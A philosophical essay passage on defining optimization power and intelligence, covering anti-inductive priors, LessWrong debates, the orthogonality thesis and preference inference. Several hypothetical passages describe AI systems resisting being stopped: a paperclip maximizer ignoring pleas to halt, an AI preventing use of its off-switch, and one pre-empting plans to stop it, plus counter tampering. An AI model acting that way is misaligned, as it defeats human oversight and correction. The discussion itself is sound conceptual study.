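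A program that tries every possibility would get the top score for optimization power if it had unlimited time. Yudkowsky had suggested dividing optimization power by the resources used, which is why he calls evolution stupid by human standards even though humans can't yet build a butterfly. Armstrong thought the basic measure already dealt with the problem, as long as it was applied to an actual machine with its own hardware and deadline. A machine that needs a thousand years to finish its search but will be destroyed in one achieves nothing and scores zero.

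But the score then depends on the machine's circumstances as well as the machine. The economist Robin Hanson asked in 2008 what distinguished optimization power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) similarly objects to the goal-achievement definition, which he says would make Stalin the most intelligent person who ever lived. An anti-inductive king could also score very well if his ministers were not anti-inductive and he did not interfere with their work.

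*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) replaces the count of outcomes with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. A score of two bits then means that the chance of doing at least this well under the default was 1/4. This removes the printer's extra 33 bits if the default makes very long numbers suitably unlikely, but most of the difficulty is now in choosing the default. For example, winning 7 coins at the all-red urn scores 3 bits if the visitor's default is to toss a coin, but zero if her default is to follow Laplace's rule, because she would have won 7 coins anyway.

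In the comments, one reader argued that finding the right default is more or less the whole problem. Getting a taco is harder in a desert than in Berkeley, and a measure of optimization should reflect that, but estimating how likely a taco was in each place already requires knowing how hard it is to get one. Another reader worried that nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who could foresee everything. The defence was that the measure depends on how surprising the outcome would be without the optimizer, which even someone who knows about the optimizer can work out.

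The same post also tries to account for how much better one outcome is than another. Utilities have no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to all of them or doubling them should not change a satisfactory measure. One candidate measures each utility from the worst possible outcome, then calculates what share of the default expected total comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. In the coin game, the totals of 6 and 7 provide 13/28 of it, so winning 6 coins scores 1.1 bits. Suppose the list also included an outcome with zero probability in which the visitor loses a million coins. All the real outcomes would be almost equally good by comparison, so the share would drop to about 1/4 and the score would rise to 2 bits. Another candidate, based on work by John Wentworth, makes one extra bit equal to one extra unit of utility, so measuring the prizes in half-coins would double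 the visitor's advantage over a rival. The post ends without settling on a measure.

### A wand that turns everything to gold

Yudkowsky's short definition of intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", not raw optimization power. A participant in a later online discussion tried to refute the simpler view that intelligence is raw optimization power by describing a magic wand that turns any solid object it touches into gold, in every environment and despite every attempt to prevent it. Very few of an object's possible end states are solid gold, so the wand hits a very small target each time, but it obviously isn't intelligent.

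Dividing by resources makes the problem worse, because the wand uses hardly any. The "cross-domain" requirement seems more promising, since the wand can do only one thing. The critic answered that the same is true of a paperclip maximizer, an imagined agent that is highly competent and wants only to make paperclips.

This answer confuses what an agent wants with what it can do. The paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, but it can learn a language, negotiate for steel and design a factory, all of which it may have to do to get more of them. If an object lies on the far side of a river, the wand does nothing until somebody carries it across. The critic preferred to define intelligence as abstract thought, or the ability to recognise patterns in patterns. An opponent objected that this replaces one hard definition with another.

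*Measuring Optimization Power* suggests a different way to exclude the wand. If a coin always comes up heads, saying so predicts everything it does, and there is no need to add that it wants to. The wand has an equally short description, and so does the lamp that contradicts its forecasts. Talk of goals is useful when an observer can foresee the result but not the steps, as with a strong chess player. Yudkowsky acknowledges that this depends on the observer. A powerful enough mind could predict a human by following the parts of the brain like the parts of a machine, without mentioning goals, yet the human would be no less intelligent. So the criterion works better as a test of when it helps to call something an optimizer than as a definition of intelligence.

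### Can a prior prefer complicated theories?

None of this shows that the strange minds are possible. A commenter on *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, using the name Unknown, argued that an anti-Occamian prior can't exist, because probabilities must shrink towards zero along any infinite list of hypotheses, including one that starts with the simplest. A comment on *Against Occam's Razor* proves this for every prior.

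Peter Turney replied that Unknown had removed all the meaning from Occam's razor. The proof does not depend on the list running from simple to complex. If the hypotheses are listed alphabetically or shuffled, the ones far enough down the list will again be improbable. If this is all the razor amounts to, nobody can fail to use it, and the advice to use it is as empty as "A is A". Unknown accepted that every ordering was Occamian in this sense but maintained that the razor still has content, because a person has to choose some ordering, and the true hypothesis will then have finitely many others ahead of it and infinitely many behind it.

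Turney has the stronger argument here, because "finitely many" can be any finite number. *What is an anti-Occamian prior* (2023) considers a prior under which simpler hypotheses are less likely throughout the first N, where N is so large that nobody will ever get past it. The proof applies to this prior, but its conclusion only holds beyond N, so it never matters in practice. The post also raises the question of whether a brain of limited size could use such a prior. A brain could store a description of N, since some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. But over half of the probability in the first N hypotheses belongs to the more complicated half, and nearly all of those are too long for any brain to hold.

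Donald Hobson suggested a more practical version in the replies. The agent starts by giving every string of bits the same probability, then lowers a string's probability whenever it finds a short program that produces that string. If the strings are ten bits long and the first nine bits were all 0, only two strings are left, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. If the agent has cut the probability of ten zeros to a tenth of the other string's, it gives another 0 a chance of 1/11, the same chance the anti-Laplacian rule gives another red ball after nine reds.

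However, fewer than one string in 500,000 has a program at least twenty bits shorter than itself, so the procedure leaves nearly all strings alone. On most data, this agent learns practically nothing. It becomes anti-inductive only after discovering a pattern, and it has to be good at discovering patterns to bet against them.

The choice of reference machine also affects which strings have short programs. Another commenter in the 2008 thread doubted that "simple" has any fixed meaning apart from a prior, since people can always find a way to describe the outcomes a prior makes most likely as simple. The term "anti-Occamian" therefore requires an agreed measure of simplicity, much as "counter-inductive" required an agreed vocabulary after Goodman.

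### What an anti-Laplacian mind is sure of

The same commenter asked for an anti-regular prior over all possible observations, since a formula for only the next ball might not define a coherent one. The anti-Laplacian rule does define a coherent prior, because its probabilities for red and white always add up to 1. Each new draw therefore divides the whole probability of a sequence between its two continuations. The figures for three draws are as follows.

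| First three balls | Laplace's rule | Anti-Laplacian rule |
|---|---|---|
| red, red, red | 1/4 | 1/24 |
| red, red, white | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| red, white, red | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| white, red, red | 1/12 | 1/6 |

Each column adds up to 1/2, and the four sequences with the colours swapped supply the other half.

Under Laplace's rule, the three sequences with two reds and one white are equally probable. Statisticians call a prior exchangeable if the order of observations never affects their probability. The anti-Laplacian prior isn't exchangeable, because it assigns a lower probability to two reds in a row than to two reds with a white between them.

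No exchangeable prior over an endless series can be anti-inductive. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that an agent with such a prior reasons as if every ball had the same unknown chance of being red. A red ball is more likely if that chance is high, so seeing one can only raise the probability of another or leave it unchanged. An agent that thinks a red ball makes further reds less likely must believe either that order matters or that the series will end.

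Yudkowsky's example of a sensible-looking route to anti-induction works for only a limited number of observations. He imagines that a paper slip drawn from a barrel each day determines whether the sun rises. The barrel holds a limited number of slips marked "Yes", and nobody puts a slip back, so every sunrise makes the next one less likely. An agent that is certain there are a thousand such slips is certain of darkness after the thousandth sunrise. If the sun rises anyway, Bayes's rule would require the agent to divide by zero, so its new beliefs are undefined. The anti-Laplacian rule avoids this problem because, even after a thousand reds, it gives another red a chance of 1 in 1,002.

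The anti-Laplacian prior's rule is exactly right for Friedman's urn, where the share of red tends to one half in the long run. An agent with this prior is therefore surer of a balanced result than someone who is certain that a coin is fair. The number of heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, while the number of reds in 10,000 draws from Friedman's urn typically differs by about 29, because any surplus of red makes white more likely. A comment in the 2008 thread asked whether an anti-regular universe would be "regularly anti-regular, or anti-regularly anti-regular". The anti-Laplacian prior describes the first kind, in which streaks end according to a law that never changes.

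The agent gains little even when this law holds. Its forecasts stay close to 1/2, and over 10,000 draws from Friedman's urn they beat a constant forecast of 1/2 by an average of only about two bits in total. It falls behind much faster in a steady world, where twenty reds in a row give it a log loss of 65 bits, compared with 20 bits for the constant forecast and 4.4 bits for Laplace's rule.

### When the rule applies to itself

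The strange beings reply that their priors have never worked before, which suggests that they also reason anti-inductively about their own method. Under Salmon's rules, this can lead to conflict when a machine alternates between two results. With probabilities, one can follow the conflict to higher levels of reasoning.

Suppose the anti-Laplacian visitor records her guesses and applies her rule to that record as well. At the all-red urn, nine balls have come out and she has guessed white each time. From the nine red balls, her rule gives the next ball a 10/11 chance of being white, and from her nine failures, it gives her next guess the same chance of being right. The two figures will match however long she keeps losing.

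If balls are drawn in alternating colours, starting with red, an anti-inductive agent has seen 5 reds and 4 whites after nine draws. Her rule therefore gives white a 6/11 chance of coming next. But she guessed correctly all four previous times that one colour was ahead, so the same rule gives her next guess only a 1/6 chance of being right. These figures contradict each other, because her next guess is white. If she relies on her record of guesses, she switches to red and is wrong.

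She might then check how reliable the record has been. It has led her to expect failure on three occasions and was wrong each time, so her rule gives it a 4/5 chance of being right now. At any further level of checking, she will approve of the level below for the same reason, and she ends up trusting a method that has always failed. A visitor who applies Laplace's rule in the same way is in the position of Salmon's inductivist. She uses her record to correct her guess and approves of the correction at every further level.

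A commenter on *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* imagined an anti-inductive gambler, Jim, playing a roulette wheel secretly rigged so that he wins every bet. The more his method works, the less he should expect it to keep working, so the commenter asked whether success would eventually make him reject it. It would if he reasoned about his method as he reasons about everything else. But any method he switched to would also win, so he would soon have the same reason to abandon that one.

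An agent whose only prior is about the balls avoids this problem, but it can't give the strange beings' reply either, because it always expected its rule to work. By its own calculation, the chance of twenty reds in a row was about 1 in 50 billion billion, yet it keeps the rule because its prior contains no alternative.

Yudkowsky thinks no argument that starts from no assumptions could persuade an anti-inductive agent. He uses his current reasoning to examine itself, and trusts induction because it has usually worked and because natural selection explains how brains that use it came to fit the world. He denies that this is as bad as believing a sheet of paper that reads "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom weighs 20 grams". There is a plausible causal story about how a brain could come to match its surroundings, but nothing about how the words got onto the paper connects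 them with helium.

An anti-inductive agent would have trouble giving a similar account of itself. A computer can run the anti-Laplacian rule because its circuits behave the same way every time and its prior is only about coloured balls. If the prior covered the circuits too, the computer would predict that an addition that had always come out right would come out wrong next time, but it needs addition to calculate the chance of a red ball.

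## The 2013 dispute: excluding anti-inductive minds, and intelligence as threat

Yudkowsky called his anti-inductive agents possible minds without arguing that they count as minds. In 2013, LessWrong readers disputed the label in the comments on Chris Hallquist's post *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science*. One commenter, who had mostly accepted that no moral argument could persuade every possible mind, answered "Waah?" to Hallquist's claim that this was equally true of mathematics and science.

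Hallquist's post lists minds that no scientific argument could persuade. It starts with minds that reject modus ponens, the rule that "B" follows from "if A then B" and "A", and also includes counter-inductive minds and non-learners. The example for modus ponens comes from a Lewis Carroll dialogue in which a tortoise asks Achilles to imagine somebody who accepts the premises of an argument but not its conclusion. Achilles agrees to add a premise stating that if the others are true, the conclusion is true. The doubter accepts that too but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles needs another premise, and so on forever. Adding premises can't replace the step of inferring the conclusion from them.

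Hallquist admitted that minds like these would probably never evolve and wouldn't last long if someone programmed them. He found it easier to imagine a mind that copes well with most of life but can't be persuaded on one question, such as a young-earth creationist whom no evidence could move. The existence of such a person wouldn't make the age of the Earth a matter of opinion. Hallquist concluded that the existence of minds immune to moral arguments is no better reason to think morality is a matter of opinion.

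### The charge of a dodge

One reader replied that people use "universally compelling" in two senses. In the first, the argument would convince anything at all, even a rock, and clearly no such argument exists. In the second, it would convince any "sufficiently sane/intelligent" mind. The reader expected all such minds to eventually accept relativity and quantum mechanics, at least as approximations. A sane and intelligent paperclip maximizer would accept them, but no argument would make it value life or beauty.

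This made the dispute depend on who counts as sufficiently sane and intelligent. Nick Tarleton had written that he wasn't sure whether things with a binomial monkey prior or an anti-inductive prior "deserve to be called 'minds'". He had the same doubt about things without modus ponens, though something like it somewhere in the machinery would be enough, even in a creature that did nothing interesting with sentences.

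Said Achmiz restated Tarleton's doubt as a definition and called it "a dodge, at best". If people only call something a mind if their arguments convince it, their arguments convince every mind only because of how they use the word. Achmiz pointed out that the same move would protect any claim. Someone could say that a mind that doesn't find ice cream delicious must lack some special property, and so can hardly be called a mind.

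The commenter TheAncientGeek saw nothing viciously circular in arguing that whatever meets all the criteria for being an X is an X. He suggested that one could inspect a mind's program, and that if it had everything it needed and still rejected our arguments, we might be the ones who were wrong. Achmiz asked how he was supposed to inspect the code of the minds around him.

People mostly have to judge each other's reasoning from the outside, but they needn't use the disputed argument as evidence. Ordinary inferences about trains, weather and shopping will show whether somebody reasons well. Excluding a creature because it reasons badly in such everyday cases isn't evasive, even if it also rejects an argument we like. Tarleton's doubt has these grounds if the creature is counter-inductive about everything, because it probably couldn't use words or pick up a stone. His case would be much weaker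 against an agent that is anti-inductive only about coloured balls.

### A criterion that doesn't mention our arguments

Achmiz also asked whether anyone had a criterion of sanity that they hadn't chosen with persuasion in mind. Tyrrell McAllister answered by defining an agent as sane or intelligent enough if it has a strong enough tendency to draw true conclusions from a "sufficiently wide variety" of evidence.

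The criterion doesn't mention modus ponens, induction or anybody's arguments. McAllister agreed that people who use the criterion will expect a sane agent to follow modus ponens, since they believe it leads to true conclusions. But that expectation is a further belief, not part of what "sane" means. To separate the two, he imagined an "impossible possible world" where modus ponens doesn't hold. By his criterion, a sane agent there wouldn't use it.

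An example from induction makes the same point without requiring anything impossible. If the colours alternated at every stall in the fairground, the anti-Laplacian visitor would do much better than a visitor who uses Laplace's rule, as she did in the alternating world. If these stalls were all the evidence anyone ever met, she would be the saner of the two by McAllister's criterion. The definition that Achmiz attacked, which requires an inductive prior, would still favour the Laplacian visitor.

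McAllister therefore answers the charge. Under his criterion, "Sufficiently sane minds reason inductively" is a claim about the world that could be false, and is no longer true by definition.

McAllister's criterion won't persuade an anti-inductive reasoner to change, however. She can agree that nearly all her past inferences were false. But a tendency also covers future cases, and she expects her failures to end, so she can accept his wording and still consider herself sane. The phrase "sufficiently wide variety" also doesn't specify which bodies of evidence count or how much weight each gets, so the criterion depends on a prior over environments, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

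### An intelligent machine with a pointless goal

Another commenter suggested that, by this criterion, the paperclip maximizer should count as insufficiently sane because it forms no true inferences about morality. The reply was that the machine knows what is moral but doesn't care.

LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizers* (2009) describes a paperclip-maximizing machine that starts with roughly human intelligence. It might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them or start making them. It would also try to make itself more intelligent, because it would then produce more paperclips.

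The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's (2012) claim in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent's intelligence, whether low or high, places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. Armstrong defends a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence*, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as impractical theoretical designs such as AIXI and as physically possible machines.

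The commenter nshepperd gave a short argument for this in 2013. Suppose a programmer has a method for working out which actions lead to which outcomes. The programmer can then build an agent that always takes the action leading to any chosen outcome. If somebody begs the agent to stop, it can fully understand the plea and still continue, because stopping would not bring about that outcome.

The commenter A1987dM compared this to the Pebblesorters, imaginary beings who care about which numbers of pebbles form correct heaps. They could convince a paperclip maximizer that 15 isn't prime, but they couldn't necessarily convince it to stop making heaps of 15.

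This makes the maximizer sane by McAllister's criterion, unless some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them. If such truths exist, the maximizer's indifference would show that it had failed to understand something. The criterion doesn't settle whether they exist.

TheAncientGeek objected to the word "rational" instead. When someone pursues an arbitrary goal obsessively and efficiently, he wrote, people are more likely to call it monomania than sanity. In everyday use, a rational person is also open to good arguments, including unwelcome ones. He was right about everyday use, but the choice of word doesn't affect what the machine would do.

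The commenter cousin_it had made that reply a year earlier, in the thread *Evidence for the orthogonality thesis*. He reported several conversations in which he described a machine that considers every action in turn and picks the one that produces the most paperclips. When the other person objected that it wouldn't be truly intelligent, he answered, "Who cares about definitions of words?" The other person then conceded that the machine could be very dangerous because it would be so efficient. Cousin_it added under his breath that this was his own definition of "superintelligent".

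Another commenter, Dmytry, doubted that such a machine would be easy to build. Dmytry said that a machine told to make paperclips might put one in a box lined with mirrors and report that there were infinitely many, or it might alter the part of itself that does the counting. In reply, cousin_it described a program that searches for an action satisfying a fixed mathematical description of the world. Altering the counter doesn't satisfy that description, so the program would reject that action and try the next one. The two never agreed on whether this would work for a machine that has to learn about the world for itself. For defining intelligence, it is enough that such a machine is possible.

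### "A threat to my values"

In the 2013 discussion, a commenter called Armok_GoB proposed defining "sufficiently sane/intelligent" as "effective enough in the real world to pose a threat to my values", which is similar to an earlier remark by cousin_it. Armok_GoB said that a paperclip maximizer and a flu virus qualify, but an anti-inductive AI does not.

This avoids the dodge, because a system can threaten someone's values whatever it thinks of their arguments. It also removes the need to weight different environments, because it uses only one, the real world.

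Someone asked how the project to teach mathematics to the flu virus was going, and Armok_GoB answered that the virus hadn't been wrong about anything so far.

The joke about the virus raises a serious problem. The discussion needed a name for the minds that good arguments in mathematics and science would eventually convince. If that group includes the virus, no argument can convince all its members, and the distinction between the two senses of "universally compelling" disappears. Neither the virus nor a rock has been wrong about anything, but McAllister's criterion excludes both because they don't make inferences.

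Armok_GoB's three verdicts also depend on what "effective" means. If it means having large effects, an asteroid on course for Earth qualifies. An anti-inductive AI in charge of a chemical plant might qualify too, because it could easily kill many people by distrusting every gauge that had always been accurate and relying on the ones that had always been wrong.

If "effective" instead means good at bringing about some particular result, the asteroid no longer qualifies, and neither does the AI, which was trying to run the plant safely. For the virus to qualify, there must be some result it is good at bringing about, most obviously more copies of itself, although a virus doesn't want copies the way a person wants money. So the verdicts on the virus and the AI are consistent if "effective" has this second meaning and the result doesn't have to be something the system wants.

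Even then, the conclusion about the AI holds only if anti-induction ruins most of what it does. An AI that ran factories and armies competently and was anti-inductive only about lottery numbers would be as dangerous as any other AI. A person who owned a thoroughly anti-inductive forecaster and knew its rule might be just as dangerous, because they could reverse each forecast before using it.

### Obstacles, poison and backward worlds

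Other commenters looked for something that the paperclip maximizer has and the rock lacks. One described a test in which you let the maximizer into your solar system, watch how it makes paperclips, and then put simple obstacles in its way. Before long it would have removed them or found a way around them, and there would be even more paperclips.

William James used the same kind of test in 1890. If a card covers a magnet, iron filings press against the card forever instead of going round it, but if a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he soon finds another way to reach her.

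The test explains why the asteroid seems so unlike the maximizer. If engineers nudge an asteroid off course, it follows its new path and never steers back. The flu virus is harder to classify. A single particle does nothing new when it meets a vaccinated person. Over a few seasons, however, mutation and selection produce strains that infect people despite the vaccine, without any part of the virus population having to work out how.

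The commenter who described the test couldn't quite imagine what an anti-inductive mind would do, but guessed that it would probably act at random and soon destroy itself. Another commenter objected that measuring optimization power requires a prior over environments, and that anti-inductive minds optimize effectively in anti-inductive worlds. For example, in a world where doors opened only to keys that had failed before, such a mind would get through doors faster than we would.

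The same commenter doubted that a world, or a proper probability distribution, could be anti-inductive in the long run. The commenter was right about a preference for complicated hypotheses but wrong about repeated events, for which Friedman's urn is a counterexample. Anti-inductive forecasts gain very little from that urn, so the alternating stalls are a better example of effective optimization.

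The objection is a good answer to the claim that anti-inductive minds can't optimize anywhere, but it doesn't apply to Armok_GoB's question, which was only about the real world.

A commenter called dspeyer gave the example of a mind that doesn't want to die, knows that drinking a certain poison will kill it, and concludes that it should therefore drink the poison. He wrote that we needn't consider such a mind for long, because it drinks the poison and is then no longer a mind. He suggested considering only minds that can function in a moderately complex environment. He defined a mind as functioning if it tends to get what it desires more often than it would if it didn't desire it.

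The definition works surprisingly well on the anti-Laplacian visitor. At the all-red urn, she guesses white because she wants coins. If she didn't care about coins and guessed at random, she would win half the time. Wanting coins makes her less likely to get them, so she doesn't function there. She does function at the alternating stalls, where she wins more often than chance. The word "moderately" doesn't help to choose between these environments, because the one where she fails is simpler.

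Functioning also differs from surviving. One reader complained that dspeyer's argument rules out minds that want to die. But a mind that wants to die and drinks poison gets what it wants, so it functions by dspeyer's definition. If it reasoned anti-inductively, it would refuse the poison and live on without getting what it wanted.

Dspeyer hoped that some arguments, at least in mathematics, would compel every functioning mind. Kaj Sotala replied that a mind can be better off ignoring a particular argument, and that many people already benefit from ignoring scientific arguments in favour of religious ones. When someone asked how a mind could ignore modus ponens without harm, another reader suggested that it might do so only in some situations. Dspeyer's proposal therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that a functioning mind must get many practical inferences right, though it can reject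 almost any single argument.

Vaniver, another participant, thought it reasonable to make optimization a precondition for being a mind, though not the only one. An optimizer takes in information, responds to it and narrows the range of possible futures. A critic answered that if any result can count as the better one, the precondition excludes nothing, because an observer can declare whatever a system brings about to be its aim. The same problem arises when optimization power is applied to the visitor at the all-red urn, because her steady losses look like success to anyone who thinks she wants to lose.

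### Seven systems compared

The following table applies the three main definitions, McAllister's criterion, and the obstacle test to seven systems. The threat column is written from the point of view of someone who values human life. The "harmless genius" is a brilliant mathematician who wants only to prove theorems.

| System | Achieves goals in many environments | Adapts | Threatens the speaker's values | Forms true inferences | Gets round obstacles |
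|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | No | No | No | No | No |
| Flu virus | No | As a population | Yes | No | As a population |
| Asteroid heading for Earth | No | No | Only if any large effect counts | No | No |
| Paperclip maximizer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anti-inductive reasoner | Not if most are steady | Disputed | No, according to Armok_GoB | Not in a steady world | Not in a steady world |
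| Market | No clear goals | Yes | Sometimes | Often, through prices | No clear goals |
| Harmless genius | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The definitions agree about the rock and the paperclip maximizer. Dspeyer's idea of functioning would give much the same results as the first column, since systems without desires can't function in his sense.

The market is the most awkward entry. Suppose a drought halves the harvest. The price of grain rises within hours, merchants ship grain from places where it is cheaper, and farmers elsewhere plant more. This is a quick and sensible response to news. The higher price may also leave poor families unable to afford bread, so the market can threaten some people's lives while serving others well. If smugglers get round a government ban on grain imports, it is natural to say that they wanted to make money, but it is much less clear that the market wanted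 anything.

The threat definition differs from the others on the flu virus and the harmless genius. It counts the virus as intelligent, which no other definition does unless the whole population is treated as one system. It also excludes the genius, who qualifies under all the others.

### Deciding what to guard against

A government deciding how to protect its citizens has good reason to think about viruses and paperclip maximizers together, and to worry much less about an anti-inductive AI that can't find its own power supply. It doesn't need to decide first whether any of them is intelligent.

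Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* similarly uses "advanced" as an informal term for "AI we need to take seriously", however the system is designed. It imagines a philosophy student who argues that a machine can never be truly intelligent because it is merely deterministic. It suggests replying that if the machine is building a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, it doesn't matter whether anybody calls it intelligent.

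*Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) calls an AI sufficiently advanced if it is smart enough that people need to start thinking about whichever difficulty is under discussion. For example, nobody needs to worry that an AI will stop people from pressing its off-switch until the AI knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would keep the AI from achieving its other goals.

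This is more useful than asking only whether something is a threat, because different threats call for different defences. Engineers can publish a plan for deflecting an asteroid years in advance because the asteroid can't react to it. Flu strains may evolve to escape this year's vaccine, but they can't adapt in advance to next year's. A paperclip maximizer might read a plan to stop it and act before anyone could carry it out. To choose a defence, a planner has to know what the system can learn and how it responds to obstacles, which is close to what the rival definitions are meant to describe.

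One of Arbital's readers concluded that an advanced agent needn't be very "smart", since "advanced" just means able to affect the world a lot. That fairly describes what Armok_GoB's definition measures, but it is a little unfair to Arbital, whose list consists mostly of mental abilities such as understanding human psychology.

As an account of intelligence, the threat definition wrongly excludes the harmless genius. If the mathematician started using her talents to break into hospital computers, she would qualify, although she would be no cleverer than before. Similarly, the virus could stop qualifying without changing at all, if somebody invented a vaccine that worked against every strain.

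A harder case comes from the 2012 discussion, where Dmytry imagined an agent whose goals include keeping the world as it would have been without the agent. A more intelligent agent with the same goals would search through more plans and find ones with fewer side effects, so it might visibly change the world less than a duller one. Suppose two machines have to stop a leak in a museum without disturbing anything else. The duller machine tears out a wall, and the cleverer one closes a valve. An observer who judged intelligence by the size of a system's effects, or by the danger it posed to the paintings, would rank the machines in the wrong order.

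Armok_GoB was defining only "sufficiently" intelligent, so his definition can't rank systems that fall short, such as the mathematician and the rock. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the speaker's values. Someone who cared only about paperclips would have nothing to fear from the maximizer and could deny that it was sufficiently intelligent, so a critic could call the definition circular.

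## The circularity objection to definitions that refer to values

A critic who calls the threat definition circular may be making any of three complaints. The conceptual complaint is that if only minds have values, then defining a mind as something that "threatens my values" relies on the notion being defined. The evidential complaint is that people infer what a system wants by assuming it pursues its aims competently, then judge its competence by whether it gets what it wants. The third complaint is that the verdict changes with the speaker. That may be a serious fault in a definition, but it isn't circularity, because each speaker can reach a verdict without already knowing it.

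### Defining minds and values together

The values in Armok_GoB's definition are the speaker's, so we can decide whether a flu virus threatens them without deciding whether the virus has values itself. This weakens the conceptual objection. But someone who knew nothing about minds or values except that minds have values couldn't learn from the definition what a mind is.

David Lewis described a general way out of such tangles. Lewis (1970), in *How to Define Theoretical Terms*, was concerned with scientific theories that introduce several new terms at once and explain each with the help of the others. His method goes as follows:

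1. Write the whole theory as one long sentence.
2. Replace each new term with a variable, such as X or Y, and keep every word that people already understood.
3. Look for things in the world that make the resulting formula true when they take the places of the variables.
4. If exactly one set of things does so, the new terms are names for those things.

Lewis applied the method to the mind two years later, in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. He began with a detective who tells the people in a country house how X, Y and Z plotted a murder. Much of what the detective says about X concerns dealings with Y and Z, but the listeners don't object that this is circular. The story also mentions the victim, whom they knew, so they can work out who the plotters are. Lewis treated everyday psychology as a theory of the same kind. For example, someone who wants a drink and believes there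 is water in the glass tends to pick up the glass. This explains "wants" and "believes" partly in terms of each other, but people understand "glass" and "pick up" without either.

Some circular definitions still fail this test. Suppose the whole theory was that minds are the things that have values, and values are the things that minds have. Snails and snail shells fit this theory just as well. Lewis held that if several sets of things fit a theory, its new terms name nothing. The same is true when nothing fits, as with "phlogiston", the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off.

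A richer theory lowers the risk that several sets of things will fit it but raises the risk that none will. If the theory of mind includes the claim that believers come to expect whatever has happened often, an anti-inductive reasoner doesn't fit it and has no beliefs. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) raises the same difficulty with connectionism, an account of the brain that challenges a common assumption about how beliefs work inside the head. Connectionism implies that there are no beliefs only if that assumption is part of what "belief" means, and it isn't obvious what decides whether it is. Lewis reduced the problem by letting terms refer to whatever comes close enough to fitting the theory. An agent that is anti-inductive about coloured balls and normal about everything else would come close enough, but one that is anti-inductive about everything probably wouldn't.

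The conceptual objection therefore fails against anyone who can describe minds and values using many other words. This method doesn't solve the problem of relativity, because we can know what "values" means without knowing whose values count.

### Coins and rocks that always succeed

Psychologists have faced a version of the evidential complaint for a century. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. As Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart explain in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), critics of intelligence testing object that nobody can check whether the tests work without appealing to intelligence tests.

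The 2013 critic's point about optimizers is the crudest form of the objection. If an observer can count any result as the aim, every system optimizes perfectly, and the claim that something is an optimizer becomes a tautology. Suppose thirty coin tosses produce a jumbled sequence of heads and tails, one of about a billion possible sequences. If an observer decides afterwards that this exact sequence was the aim, the coin scores 30 bits of optimization power, the maximum for thirty tosses.

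Yudkowsky had considered the same example in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He answered that positing a mind has to shorten the total description of what happens. Specifying the sequence that the coin supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, as many as listing the tosses. But if a chess player wins a hundred games in a row against opponents whom an uninformed observer would have given an even chance, listing the results takes 100 bits, one for each game. Stating that the player is strong and wants to win might take 20 bits, and it predicts all the results.

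*The ground of optimization* offers another answer by defining an optimizing system as a physical process that moves predictably towards a small set of target states, from a wide range of starting points and despite disturbances along the way. A marble in a bowl fits this definition because it rolls to the bottom wherever it starts, whereas a rock on a table stays wherever somebody puts it, so different starting points lead to different end points.

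The definition excludes the rock, so it isn't empty, but it is very broad. Readers of the essay pointed out that leaves decay into soil from almost any starting condition and that people grow wrinkled. The anti-Laplacian visitor at the fairground ends up with almost no coins at any steady urn, so an observer using this definition could easily mistake losing for her target.

### Two minus signs

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can settle such questions. They studied computers designed to learn what people want by observing them, and described a person by a policy, a reward and a planner. The policy is what the person does in each situation. The reward assigns a number to each action in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns the reward into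 the policy and includes all the person's biases. They generously assumed that the observer knows the policy perfectly, even for situations that never arise.

Suppose a visitor guesses the color of a ball drawn from an urn, knowing that 90% of the balls are red. She gains a coin if she is right and loses one if she is wrong, so on average she gains 0.8 coins by saying "red" and loses 0.8 by saying "white". She says "red". Here are five ways to explain her choice.

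| Explanation | Value of saying "red" | Value of saying "white" | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She wants coins and chooses well | 0.8 | −0.8 | Takes the highest value |
| She wants to lose coins and chooses badly | −0.8 | 0.8 | Takes the lowest value |
| She wants nothing and has a habit | 0 | 0 | Says "red" regardless |
| She likes doing exactly what she does | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value |
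| She hates doing exactly what she does | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value |

Unequal prizes don't distinguish these two visitors. If a correct guess of white pays 20 coins, saying "white" is worth 1.1 coins on average, so a visitor who wants coins and chooses well will switch to white. For a visitor who wants to lose coins, "red" is worth −0.8 and "white" −1.1. She always chooses the option with the lowest value to her, so she switches too. Unequal prizes did distinguish a counter-inductivist who wants coins from an ordinary reasoner who wants to lose them, but only on the assumption that both choose whatever they expect to suit them best.

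The same trick works for any agent. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner as the planner that treats every reward as if it had the opposite sign. When this reversed planner is given the reversed reward, the two minus signs cancel and the policy stays the same. A perfectly rational agent with reward R therefore behaves like a perfectly anti-rational agent with reward −R. Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, because some planner ignores the reward and produces that policy anyway.

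The difference matters to anybody who wants to help. Suppose a friend can give the visitor ten coins, take ten away or leave her alone. If the friend gives her ten and she wanted to lose, she ends up 20 coins away from her best outcome. Leaving her alone limits the possible damage to 10, half the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a general theorem that, whatever a helper does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes the helper's choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

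### Why simplicity doesn't choose

The usual remedy for too many hypotheses is an Occam prior. Here it would give more weight to simpler pairs of planner and reward.

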